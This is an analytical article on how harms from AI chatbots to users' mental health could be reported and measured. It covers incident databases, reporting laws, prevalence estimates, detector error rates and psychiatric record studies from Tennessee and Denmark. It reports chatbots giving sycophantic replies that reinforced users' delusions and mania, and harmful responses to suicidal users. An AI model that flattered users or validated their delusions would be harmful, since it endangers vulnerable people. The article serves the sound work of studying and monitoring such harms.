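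Finally, Reiter points out in *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs* that Britain and many other countries require reports of harmful incidents with medicines, medical devices and consumer products, but have no comparable rule for chatbots. This gap may matter more than any of the statistical problems, because much of FAERS comes from manufacturers who are obliged to report. Even with that obligation, systems like FAERS receive only about 6% of adverse events, according to an estimate cited in *Evaluation of link between COVID-19 adjacent spike in hydroxychloroquine use*. At that rate, 40 reports would represent roughly 670 events, but the share reported varies by type of event, and nobody has estimated it for chatbots.

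### Where people can report now

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor are the best-known public collections of reports on AI harms. Both rely mainly on news stories but select them differently.

The AI Incident Database takes submissions from volunteers, and human editors decide what counts as an incident. It held 1,460 incidents by mid-2026. Of the 5,866 submissions it had received, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors, so its contents depend heavily on what those people happen to read. The OECD monitor is automated. A news service supplies clusters of articles, and language models sort them. It held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 "hazards", meaning events that could plausibly have led to an incident. It groups articles over a four-day window, so a death can be counted twice if it returns to the news when the family sues.

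*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* searched the OECD monitor and the AI Incident Database for entries matching its monitoring question on suicide and self-harm. The OECD monitor had 77 matches for 2025. Removing duplicates and general articles about the problem left three individual cases, in which four people were harmed. The AI Incident Database had only 12 matches for 2025, but the software estimated that they described between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm. Almost all of these came from two entries, one about OpenAI's statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thinking and the other about harmful chatbot characters on several platforms. An entry in these databases can therefore represent one death, no deaths or a company's estimate for its entire user base. The databases are useful for finding cases to investigate, but the number of entries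 is a poor measure of how much harm there is.

The Human Line Project collects stories specifically about harm from chatbots, some submitted through its website and others taken from the media. Reiter finds the stories moving but doesn't know whether they are representative, and notes that most people have never heard of either the project or the AI Incident Database.

Americans can also complain to the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency. *Wired* reported in October 2025 that the agency had received 200 complaints mentioning ChatGPT since the chatbot's launch, several of which described delusions, paranoia or spiritual crises. Unlike a volunteer database, the agency can investigate a company and take it to court. But its staff are not clinicians, and a complaint need not include a diagnosis, a psychiatric history or other details needed to judge a case. In December 2025,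 the national association of state attorneys general sent the leading AI companies a letter warning that "sycophantic and delusional" output was a danger to the public. *An Echo Chamber of One* treats the letter as evidence that enforcers already see this as a consumer protection matter.

### News stories as an early signal

Most of what the public knows about these cases comes from journalists. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026), the review behind Hudon's warning about how weak the anecdotes are, examined this coverage systematically. The researchers searched Google News in English and French for terms such as "AI chatbot psychosis" and screened the first 100 results of each search. They kept the 71 of 214 articles that described a specific psychiatric crisis linked in time to chatbot use. Two people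 coded each article, and the team grouped articles about the same event, which left 36 cases.

ChatGPT featured in 51 of the 71 articles. Character.AI featured in 10, all of which were about minors. We would expect roughly this pattern if journalists favored stories about the biggest product and about children, whether or not that product was especially risky or children were especially at risk.

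The team could code an outcome for 61 articles. It was suicide in 35 and psychiatric hospitalisation in 12. The review's abstract calls these 61 "cases", but there were only 36 cases, so the figures must count articles, and a suicide that ten newspapers covered would count ten times. The same applies to the finding that 19 of 21 articles about minors described a death, compared with 17 of 35 about adults.

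Lawsuits strongly affect which cases become news. Of the 45 articles with usable information on legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit. Chung and colleagues observe that a lawsuit gives reporters named people, a clear story and documents to quote. Only 4 of the 71 articles explicitly raised another explanation for the crisis.

The search allowed articles from November 2022 onwards, but all 71 appeared between September 2025 and January 2026. Chung and colleagues describe this as a period of intensified media attention. They may be right, but the first 100 results of a news search also tend to be recent, and the best-known Character.AI lawsuit had already made headlines in October 2024. The dates are therefore poor evidence that harm was increasing.

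News stories have one advantage over the average drug report, which is that reporters have often seen part of the exposure itself. Chat logs or screenshots were the main evidence in 34 of the 61 coded articles. That is quite good evidence for a first signal, and the stories gave clinicians a reason to search their own records and an idea of what to look for.

Compilations of news stories need more caution, because details change in the retelling. Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (2025) gathered reports of harm from journals and the press between November 2024 and July 2025, and states that it is anecdotal. It mixes real events with tests in which nobody was hurt, and in at least one place it confuses the two. It says that someone "stress tested" Replika by expressing an intent to kill the Queen, but the article it cites is about the real break-in at Windsor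 Castle.

### What the law requires companies to report

As of May 2026, only the European Union, California and New York had laws requiring reports of AI incidents, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*. Most of these laws cover catastrophes or specialised systems. A separate California law on companion chatbots requires yearly totals instead of incident reports.

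| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Would it capture an ordinary user's psychiatric crisis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Mainly providers of "high-risk" systems | Deaths, serious harm to health and other serious incidents | Rarely, because ordinary chatbots are not normally "high-risk" |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents | Possibly, if the company learns of a death or serious harm and suspects its model |
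| California SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Catastrophic harm, dangerous security breaches and loss of control | No |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers of the largest models | Similar events to SB 53, within 72 hours | No |
| California SB 243, from July 2027 | Operators of companion chatbots | The yearly number of referrals to crisis services | Only as part of a total, and only if the chatbot made a referral |

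Article 73 of the EU AI Act generally gives providers 15 days to report a serious incident, or 10 days after a death. The rules for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying many of them until as late as December 2027. The delay hardly matters for ordinary chatbots, because the Act's high-risk list covers uses such as hiring, policing and credit scoring and doesn't include chatbots sold for conversation or general help. A therapy chatbot regulated as a medical device could count as high-risk.

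Article 55 is more promising. Since August 2025 it has applied to the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The Act's definition of a "serious incident" includes one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to someone's health. The accompanying code of practice, which companies can choose to sign, explicitly includes mental health and gives them 15 days to report serious harm. A suicide or a psychotic episode that ends in hospital could therefore count. But a company can only report an incident it knows about. Hospitals don't have to tell OpenAI that a patient had been using ChatGPT, and when a user stops logging on, the company can't tell whether they were hospitalized or just lost interest. The Act also doesn't require the authorities to publish the reports they receive, so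 the public might not learn of them.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A hundred suicides in separate homes would not meet this definition because they would not be a single incident. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law.

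SB 243 is the only one of these laws written with suicidal users in mind. As enacted in October 2025, it requires operators to tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how often they referred users to crisis services, and to describe how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. The reports may not include personal information, so nobody can use them to learn what happened to the users afterwards. The totals will also be hard to interpret, because a company will report more referrals if it improves its detection and none if its chatbot misses every warning sign. They will probably also exclude users who become delusional without mentioning suicide.

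### Extending Yellow Card or building something new

The MHRA's reporting website invites reports about ["software, apps and artificial intelligence"], but only where these are medical devices. Software is likely to be a device if it is intended for a medical purpose, according to the MHRA's *Electronic Prescribing and Medicines Administration Systems*. The agency has also asked family doctors to report errors by AI tools used in their practices, such as those that transcribe appointments, according to Pulse Today's *MHRA asks GPs to report all AI inaccuracies to Yellow Card scheme*. A doctor can therefore report a transcription tool that invents a symptom, but a mother whose son became delusional after weeks of talking to a general-purpose chatbot has no clear place to report this.

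*An Echo Chamber of One* argues for adapting Yellow Card because clinicians now see only the patients, companies see only the conversations, and regulators have the power to act but receive no signal of harm. Extending an existing scheme would be quick because the forms, staff and software are already there. But widening the form would not by itself require companies to report. Reiter wants governments to require vendors to report and to make reporting easier for users.

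Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025), in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, propose a reporting system for AI that would route reports through existing agencies where possible. They compared 11 reporting systems, from vaccines to aviation, and concluded that combining mandatory and voluntary reporting works best. AI developers would have to report a short list of severe events, and anyone could report lesser ones. Companies that reported promptly and honestly would get some protection from penalties. This protection is modeled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which shields pilots who report their own mistakes.

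Legal protection for companies that report harm is a harder question for chatbots, because many of the worst cases are already in court. A company that reports a suicide may be giving evidence to the family's lawyers, so without protection it has a reason not to investigate closely. But too much protection could block a family's legitimate claim. A reasonable compromise would be to bar the use of the report itself as an admission of fault, while leaving the company liable for what its chatbot did.

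An open system might receive more reports than it could handle, so Gailmard and colleagues want the compulsory list to start short. The volume alone seems manageable. If one in a thousand of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users filed a report each year, that would make 1.2 million reports, a fifth of what the FDA already receives. The FDA's old databases cost about $37 million a year to run, or roughly $6 a report. Assessment is the expensive part, because someone has to distinguish a psychotic episode from a complaint about a rude answer. Requiring a few basic fields and sending only severe outcomes to clinicians would help. But a short list could easily leave out a single user's breakdown if it were based on the examples Gailmard and colleagues give, which are safety-critical failures, malicious behaviour by AI systems and security breaches.

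The objection about bias is stronger. Reports would come disproportionately from users of the biggest product, from the most articulate families and after news coverage, and collecting more reports would not correct this. Gailmard and colleagues accept that reports can't show the size of a risk without a denominator. This bias is a reason not to use voluntary reports to rank chatbots by danger, but it matters much less when they are used to notice new problems, because even an unrepresentative group of users can supply a signal worth investigating.

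An investigation would need the company's help, and medical device rules already offer a way to require it. The MHRA sends each report about a device to the manufacturer, which must investigate every incident that meets the legal criteria, respond formally to the agency and share its response with the person who reported it. A similar rule for chatbots would send reports to the company, the only party that can check the model version and, with the user's consent, read the whole conversation.

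## Turning reports into rates

The number of reports about a chatbot depends on how much people use it, how often that use does harm, and how often someone reports the harm:

reports = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms reported

Suppose people have 10 million conversations with a chatbot in one year, one conversation in 100,000 causes harm, and people report 5% of the harms. That makes 100 harms and 5 reports. The next year, use triples, a better model halves the rate of harm per conversation, and a famous lawsuit raises the share of harms reported to 20%. That makes 150 harms and 30 reports. Reports have risen sixfold, although the number of harms has risen by only half and the rate per conversation has halved. Investigators can calculate that rate from reports only if they know the number of conversations and the share of harms reported, and for chatbots they rarely know either.

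### Asking a question that data can answer

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* offers a method for estimating such rates from public sources. The method starts with a question in a fixed form, abbreviated SORT: among these subjects (S) with this opportunity for harm (O), how many risk events (R) occur in this timeframe (T)? In the paper's question about suicide and self-harm, the subjects are US users' conversations with chatbots, the opportunity is a request for support, the risk event is a reply that fails to discourage the user, and the timeframe is a calendar year. An analyst who chose teenagers instead of conversations as the subjects would need a different denominator and might get a different answer.

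The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure for two periods, using the best evidence available. Tier 1 is direct measurement by an authoritative source, such as the crash reports that driverless-car companies must file with the US government. Tier 2 combines partial sources, such as company statistics and web traffic. Tier 3 relies on experts to suggest a plausible range. Tier 4 means the analyst gives no estimate, because the experts can't agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100. The analyst can be only as confident in the final result as in the weaker of the two estimates.

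The two trends together give one of four trajectories:

| | Harm per use rising | Harm per use falling |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rising | Escalating | Mitigating |
| Exposure falling | Concentrating | Receding |

An escalating harm needs urgent investigation, while a concentrating harm requires protecting the people who are still exposed. A question is "unclassifiable" if the evidence can't establish both trends. The question about AI-assisted cyberattacks on large financial firms was unclassifiable because nobody knows how many attacks fail.

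### Harmful replies to suicidal users in 2024 and 2025

No public source counts the conversations in the suicide question, so the researchers built a Tier 2 estimate. ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025, roughly 18% of them American. The researchers used ChatGPT's share of web traffic to scale up to all the main chatbots, which gave 34 million weekly US users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.

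The next two inputs came from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied this percentage to every chatbot in every week of both years. They also estimated from OpenAI's test results that ChatGPT's default model responded badly about 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

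| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harmful responses per relevant conversation | 0.60 | 0.33 | × 0.55 |

The trajectory is therefore "mitigating", even though the total number of harmful responses rose by about 1.6 million. Someone choosing a chatbot would care more about the falling rate, while a crisis service planning its staffing would care more about the rising total.

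The researchers judged that the true harm totals were probably within a factor of two of their estimates, and the true exposure totals within a factor of 1.5. A program then drew random combinations of values from those ranges. The published formulas give a fall in harm per exposure in about 82% of the combinations and a rise in about 14%. Because the direction varies between combinations, the method then moves some weight to "unclassifiable". The final weights are 58.6% mitigating, 31.6% unclassifiable and 9.8% escalating.

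These weights depend on ranges that the researchers chose by judgement. The program also draws harm and exposure independently, although the researchers calculated harm from exposure. If they had overestimated the number of users, both totals would be too high and the error would cancel out of the rate. Taking the inputs as given, the case for a decline is therefore stronger than 58.6% suggests, but the inputs are a bigger concern than the independent draws.

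### How far the result depends on its assumptions

Replacing 0.15% with another constant percentage would leave the rate at 0.60 in 2024 and 0.33 in 2025, because the percentage multiplies both the harmful conversations and the relevant ones. But it would change the totals. If 0.3% of users had shown such signs in 2024, when ChatGPT had fewer and possibly different users, and 0.15% in 2025, there would have been 4.8 million harmful responses in 2024, and the total would have fallen in 2025 instead of rising.

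The totals are unreliable for other reasons too. The figure of 243 million weekly US users is close to the adult population of about 260 million, yet Pew found two months later that only about half of adults use chatbots. Part of the difference is probably double counting, because analysts who scale up by web traffic count a person who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini as two users. OpenAI's percentage is also a share of users in a given week, so a person who confides in a chatbot for ten weeks adds ten "conversations" to the total.

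The failure rates are the weakest input. OpenAI chose test conversations likely to elicit bad responses, and it warns that the resulting error rates do not represent average use. Anthropic's *Protecting well-being of users* shows how much the measured rate depends on the test. The company's model Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately to 97.2% of single messages with a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, but in only 56% of longer simulated conversations. When it took over real conversations, some of which an older model had already handled badly, the figure was 36%.

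If the tests overstated every failure rate tenfold, the totals would be 240,000 and 400,000 harmful responses, and the rate would still fall by almost half. But an error that affected only some months or some companies would change the trend. The assumed rates imply that harmful responses became 87% less common between GPT-4o, ChatGPT's earlier default model, and the October 2025 version of GPT-5. Clinicians who compared the two models' answers in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm found a reduction of only 52%. Other companies may not have improved at the same pace as OpenAI.

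The table shows the effect of changing these assumptions, based on a month-by-month reconstruction of the estimate from its published inputs.

| Assumption from August 2025 | Harmful responses per relevant conversation, 2025 | Total, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.33 | 4 million |
| All chatbots' failures fall by only 52% | 0.43 | about 5 million |
| ChatGPT improves as published, others not at all | 0.43 | about 5 million |
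| ChatGPT's failures fall by 52%, others' not at all | 0.49 | about 6 million |

The rate falls from its 2024 level of 0.60 in every row, so the downward trend is fairly robust, as long as ChatGPT improved in real conversations as well as in tests. OpenAI reports a 65% fall in responses that break its guidelines on suicide and self-harm in actual use, but it measured this itself, by its own standards. A falling average could also hide a rising rate in a smaller group, such as teenagers who use character apps, and the researchers suggest studying such groups separately.

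Even a perfect version of this estimate would count bad responses, not injuries, and nobody knows how many of the 4 million conversations left the user worse off.

### What companies publish about distressed users

OpenAI published its estimates in October 2025. The last column of this table applies them to OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, assuming the percentages had not changed.

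| Possible sign | Weekly users | Messages | People per week at 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 840,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.8 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.8 million |

The rows overlap because one person can show several signs. For suicide, the message figure includes implicit signs, but the user figure covers only explicit ones. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* expressed the percentages as "millions of people" a week, which fairly conveys their scale.

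These numbers show how many users appear to be in distress, not how many ChatGPT has harmed. Many of the users were probably suicidal or manic before they opened the app. If ChatGPT became better at helping suicidal people, more of them might come to it, which would raise the 0.15% figure. The figures also miss anyone whose harm does not show in the text, such as a cheerful user who has stopped seeing friends.

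We also can't tell from weekly figures how many people are affected over a year. If the same 1.8 million users showed signs of suicidal planning every week, the yearly total would be 1.8 million. If they were different people each week, it would be about 94 million. The actual total is somewhere between these, and OpenAI could narrow the range by counting how many people it flags for the first time each week.

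McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* that the results also depend on what counts as a conversation about mental health. They analysed 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations, as summarised in epocrates' *Defining mental health use of AI* (2026). The share was 0.21% when they counted only identifiable people seeking help for a psychological problem, and 4.90%, or 23 times as high, when they counted any conversation with mental health content. They recommend reporting crises, requests for clinical help and everyday emotional conversation separately.

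OpenAI's next major update on the subject, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), contains no new prevalence figures. It reports that safe responses improved by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, again on deliberately difficult cases. OpenAI warned in 2025 that its later measurements might not be comparable with earlier ones because its definitions and tools keep changing. A future figure of 0.10% for suicidal planning could therefore mean that fewer users were in danger or that OpenAI had tightened its definition.

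In *Disempowerment patterns*, Anthropic used automated classifiers, which it checked against human labels, to look for conversations with Claude that could distort a user's view of reality. If a user with vague symptoms feared a rare disease and Claude confirmed it without caveats, Anthropic rated the potential for distortion as severe. If Claude said that many conditions share those symptoms and recommended a doctor, Anthropic rated it as none. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows how users develop emotional dependency on Claude*, severe potential appeared in about one conversation in 1,300.

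That is about 0.08% of conversations. The figure is not directly comparable to OpenAI's 0.07% for psychosis and mania, which is the share of users who showed symptoms in a week. Anthropic's measure comes closer to harm caused because it includes the chatbot's part in the exchange, but it records only the potential for harm. Futurism's *Psychosis Epidemic* notes that the researchers could not explain why moderate and severe cases were becoming more common, and that nobody knows how many led to real-world harm.

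### False alarms when cases are rare

Clinicians can't read billions of messages, so these estimates rely on software that flags likely cases. Like a case definition, a detector trades sensitivity (the share of true cases it flags) against specificity (the share of non-cases it doesn't flag). When a condition is rare, even a tiny error rate among people without it can produce more false alarms than there are true cases.

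Suppose 0.07% of users are psychotic or manic, and a detector has 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity. Out of a million users, 700 are true cases and the detector flags 630 of them. It also flags 0.1% of the other 999,300, which is about 999 people. Only 630 of the 1,629 flagged users, or 39%, are true cases. The table keeps the sensitivity at 90% and varies the specificity.

| Specificity | True cases flagged | False alarms | Flagged users who are true cases |
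|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 630 | 9,993 | 6% |
| 99.9% | 630 | 999 | 39% |
| 99.99% | 630 | 100 | 86% |

With 1.2 billion users, the 99.9% detector would correctly flag 756,000 people a week, miss 84,000 and raise 1.2 million false alarms. These errors might be acceptable if a flag only displayed a banner with a helpline number, but would be intolerable if each flag sent the police to someone's door.

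OpenAI acknowledges the problem and says that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of true cases. However, it gives no sensitivity or specificity alongside its estimates, so outsiders can't correct them. The correction itself is simple:

true prevalence = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the detector flags 0.163% of users, and the formula recovers the true rate of 0.07%. If OpenAI's 0.07% were the uncorrected share of users flagged by a detector with 90% sensitivity and 99.95% specificity, the true rate would be about 0.02%. At 99.93% specificity, false alarms alone could account for all of the 0.07%.

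The study of public ChatGPT conversations has the same difficulty. Its classifier had 87% sensitivity and 95% specificity on 370 hand-coded conversations. If that specificity held for the full collection, false alarms would amount to about 5% of all conversations, roughly equal to the 4.90% flagged in total under the broader definition. The hand-coded sample may have contained more borderline cases than the full collection, in which case the classifier did better overall. Even so, the 4.90% is much less certain than a sample of 620,699 makes it seem.

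Correcting a total for false alarms doesn't show which flagged people are ill. For that, a company would need a second check, such as a clinician's review of flagged conversations.

### Deaths to expect without any chatbot effect

Epidemiologists often compare the number of deaths observed in a group with the number expected if the group had an ordinary risk. A ratio of observed to expected deaths well above 1 suggests that something about the group or its exposure raises the risk.

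The global suicide rate was 8.9 per 100,000 people in 2021, adjusted for differences in age, according to IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025), from the International Association for Suicide Prevention. Applied to 1.2 billion people, that rate gives:

1,200,000,000 × 8.9 / 100,000 ≈ 107,000 deaths a year

If ChatGPT had no effect on suicide and its weekly users had the same risk as the world population, about 107,000 of them would therefore die by suicide each year, or nearly 300 a day. Most of them would have used ChatGPT within about a week of their death, simply because they were weekly users. About 6,000 would die in the three weeks after any software update. *Global, regional, and national burden of suicide, 1990–2021* separately estimates the rate at 9.0 per 100,000, with a plausible range of 8.3 to 9.6, which would mean between 100,000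 and 115,000 deaths a year.

The real uncertainty is larger because ChatGPT's users differ from the world population in age, sex, country and income, all of which are related to suicide. If ChatGPT increased its users' suicide risk by 1%, it would cause roughly 1,000 extra deaths a year. Random variation from year to year would be only about 300 deaths, so we could detect this effect if we knew the expected number exactly, but we don't know it even to within 10%. If ChatGPT instead prevented 1,000 suicides a year, that would be just as hard to detect, and families would have no reason to report it.

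Individual deaths therefore can't show whether chatbots raise the suicide rate. Even a thousand lawsuits would be compatible with an increase, a decrease or no effect. A court may still find a company negligent in a particular case without knowing anything about rates.

WHO's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use* suggests that more than 20 people may attempt suicide for each adult who dies by it. At that ratio, ChatGPT's weekly users would make over 2 million attempts a year even if the chatbot had no effect, so reports of attempts following a conversation would be no easier to interpret than reports of deaths.

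The comparison works better in a small, heavily exposed group. Suppose 20,000 people talk to a companion app for more than eight hours a day. At the global rate, about two of them would die by suicide in a year, so ten deaths would be alarming. But such heavy users may already be lonelier and more depressed than average. If their risk was five times the global rate before they used the app, nine deaths would be expected and ten would mean little. Investigators would need to compare them with equally lonely and depressed people who don't use the app.

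### What driverless cars show about press reports

Health agencies often have to act before they have reliable counts, so they decide which phase an outbreak is in and match their response to it. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) also adapt this approach to AI in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, using six phases. One of these, "endemic", means a harm has become a persistent, routine problem.

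| Phase | Pattern of incidents |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | None on record, perhaps because nobody has detected them |
| Rare occurrence | Sporadic, at a very low rate relative to use |
| Rapid expansion and unmitigated | Growing faster than use, without effective controls |
| Endemic and unmitigated | Steady at a high rate |
| Endemic and mitigated | Continuing, but at a lower rate and less severe |
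| Rare and mitigated | Infrequent and mild, with working controls |

A harm can also move back to an earlier phase, for example if a safeguard stops working. Early phases need closer monitoring, and later ones need measures such as compulsory reporting and audits.

Abraham and colleagues used data on driverless cars to test whether press reports can identify the phase. California requires companies that test these cars on public roads to report collisions within ten days and to report the miles driven each year. The researchers compared these mandatory reports with the AI Incident Database's entries on driverless cars, which come mainly from news stories.

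The monthly counts from the two sources were only weakly correlated, at 0.12 on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Allowing for delays of up to six months in press coverage raised the correlation only to 0.20. When the researchers used the same rules to assign a phase to each month, the two sources agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. The paper counts 85 months in this comparison, though its stated dates, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74. Software that looks for abrupt shifts found five in the mandatory reports, and only two of them matched shifts in the press record.

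The comparison is somewhat unfair to the press because the database includes crashes outside California, and journalists generally report deaths and ignore minor damage. News coverage might track serious crashes better than collisions in general. Still, an analyst who had only press reports would have misjudged the trend in collisions.

Accounting for mileage also changed the trend. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of press-reported incidents stayed roughly flat, while the number per million miles appeared to fall. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the incidents are explained by more driving rather than worse driving, but the decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). National data provide stronger evidence. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* found 537 reportable crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, but driving grew even faster,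 so crashes fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. The weight on "mitigating" was 91%, much higher than for chatbots and suicide, largely because companies have to report these crashes.

Abraham and colleagues think panels of experts should decide the phase, using the statistics as one input. They read the press reports themselves and picked out important changes whose meaning the software had not captured, such as when the company Cruise arrived in California and when it withdrew. This is weak evidence for panels, because the researchers already knew the history and had seen the mandatory data. An independent panel working from press reports alone might have done worse.

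A panel asked about chatbots today would have even less evidence. The burst of news about AI-associated psychosis in late 2025 could reflect a rapid increase in cases or just more publicity. Companies could publish the number of users, conversations and hours, which would serve the same purpose as mileage. Reports of harm, like collision reports for cars, would have to come largely from hospitals and coroners, because they see what happened to the person after the conversation ended.

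## What medical records and death investigations can show

Many health agencies track flu through sentinel surveillance, in which a fixed set of doctors' practices report patients with the same symptoms in the same way each week. These practices see only a small part of a country's flu, but because the practices and the case definition stay the same, a rise in their numbers probably means a rise in flu. A similar system for chatbot harms would need a fixed group of clinics, a shared case definition and a question that staff ask every patient.

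No such network seems to exist yet. The nearest substitutes are two searches of existing psychiatric records, one in Tennessee and one in Denmark.

### Twenty-eight patients in Tennessee

Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville searched their records after noticing more patients with AI-related delusions, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). This is the Bergson study, which could have reported 3, 28 or 56 patients, depending on the definition. The researchers searched for AI-related keywords in notes from December 2022 to April 2026 on 215,712 patients in mental health care. They kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, and 73 remained after two raters read the notes and discarded chance keyword matches.

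| Group | Patients | Median age | In a first psychotic episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot use that worsened psychosis | 28 | 27.5 | 17 (61%) |
| Neutral chatbot use, such as finding recipes | 17 | 29 | 3 (18%) |
| Delusions about AI, no documented chatbot use | 28 | 36.5 | 8 (29%) |

The raters classed the chatbot as an amplifier of symptoms in 18 of the first 28 patients, as the object of the delusion in 6, as a catalyst in 3 and as a coauthor in none. One case fitted no category.

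The paper presents 0.013% (28 of 215,712 patients) as the prevalence of AI psychosis among patients with a psychosis diagnosis, but that total includes everyone in mental health care, whatever their diagnosis. If 5% of them had a psychotic disorder, the share among those patients would be 0.26%, twenty times as high.

The numerator is a bigger problem. A note mentions a chatbot only if the patient or a relative brought it up or a clinician asked, and the clinician thought it worth writing down. The 0.013% is therefore the share of patients with a documented problem, and the share who actually had one could be many times higher.

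Bergson and colleagues' figure measures something different from OpenAI's estimates that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so the two do not "converge" as the paper says. OpenAI counted signs of illness in a single week, whether or not the chatbot made anyone worse, while the Vanderbilt team counted patients whose worsening clinicians had recorded, and found 28 in 40 months. If 0.07% of the Vanderbilt patients had shown such signs in a given week, that would be about 150 people.

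Bergson and colleagues suggest that the share of first episodes is high because people may be especially vulnerable early in a psychotic illness. The share could also be high because doctors are more likely to ask a newly psychotic patient what has changed recently than someone whose schizophrenia they have treated for 15 years. The comparison with neutral users only partly accounts for this, since patients are more likely to mention using a chatbot for recipes over years of routine appointments than in an emergency.

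Patients in a first episode may still have had earlier psychiatric problems. Only 3 of the 28 patients had no history of psychiatric medication, so at least 14 of the 17 in a first episode had taken some. A few may have received it only for that episode, but the overlap is consistent with the raters finding just three catalysts.

Of the 28 cases, 24 entered the records after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a notably sycophantic model, in May 2024. That period covers 23 of the 40 months, so we would expect about 16 cases if they were evenly spread. But ChatGPT's user base grew about sixfold between January 2024 and December 2025, and news coverage probably made clinicians more alert, so the number would have risen without any change in the model. The notes also identify ChatGPT in only 15 of the 28 cases. A better test would be whether cases fell after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default in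 August 2025, but 28 patients are too few for that.

### Thirty-eight patients in Denmark

Sidse Godske Olsen, Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen and Søren Dinesen Østergaard had already done a similar search in the Central Denmark Region, which has about 1.4 million inhabitants. Their study, *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, first appeared in November 2025. *AI and mental health* (Petrova, 2026) describes how the team searched more than ten million notes on nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients, from September 2022 to June 2025, for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty likely misspellings generated by ChatGPT. They found 181 notes on 126 patients. Two researchers read each note and agreed that 38 patients had experienced potentially harmful consequences of chatbot use.

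Delusions were the most common problem, affecting 11 patients. Another 6 had suicidal thoughts, had self-harmed or had asked about methods, and 5 had eating disorders and used chatbots to fixate on calories. The other 16 had problems such as mania or compulsions. The researchers did not publish exact counts for these problems because the groups were so small that someone might be identified. A search limited to psychosis, like Vanderbilt's, would have missed most of these patients.

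The researchers also recorded apparent benefits. Thirty-two patients had used chatbots constructively, for example to learn about their symptoms, talk through problems or have company, and 20 had used them for practical tasks. These numbers can't show whether harm outweighed benefit, because a psychiatrist has more reason to note that a chatbot endorsed a delusion than that it helped with an everyday task.

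Thirty-eight of 54,000 patients is 0.07%, the same as OpenAI's figure for weekly users with signs of psychosis or mania. Most of the 38 had neither condition, so the match is a coincidence, and it gives good reason to distrust the match that Bergson and colleagues found.

The number of notes describing possible harm rose over the period. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard attributes part of the rise to staff becoming more aware of chatbots, and calls the recorded cases "the tip of the iceberg". Many cases probably did go unrecorded, since doctors in the region did not routinely ask about chatbots. But the definition of harm was broad. It included suicidal patients who asked a chatbot about methods, although they might have looked elsewhere without one.

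A search of notes can find such patients but gives little detail about how their illness developed. A later, detailed report of a single case, *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026), describes a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. He began using ChatGPT heavily for his master's thesis and moved on to personal matters. Over eight weeks he became severely manic and convinced that he had a method of predicting the stock market that would protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT consistently reinforced the belief. His doctors found no drug use or physical illness, and seven months after leaving hospital he had no symptoms and was working full-time.

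Chatbot use is a stronger candidate for a catalyst in his case than in that of Ms A, who was sleepless and taking a stimulant. But bipolar disorder often begins at around his age, and early mania can make people write and talk far more than usual, so the illness could have caused some of his heavy use.

### Asking every patient

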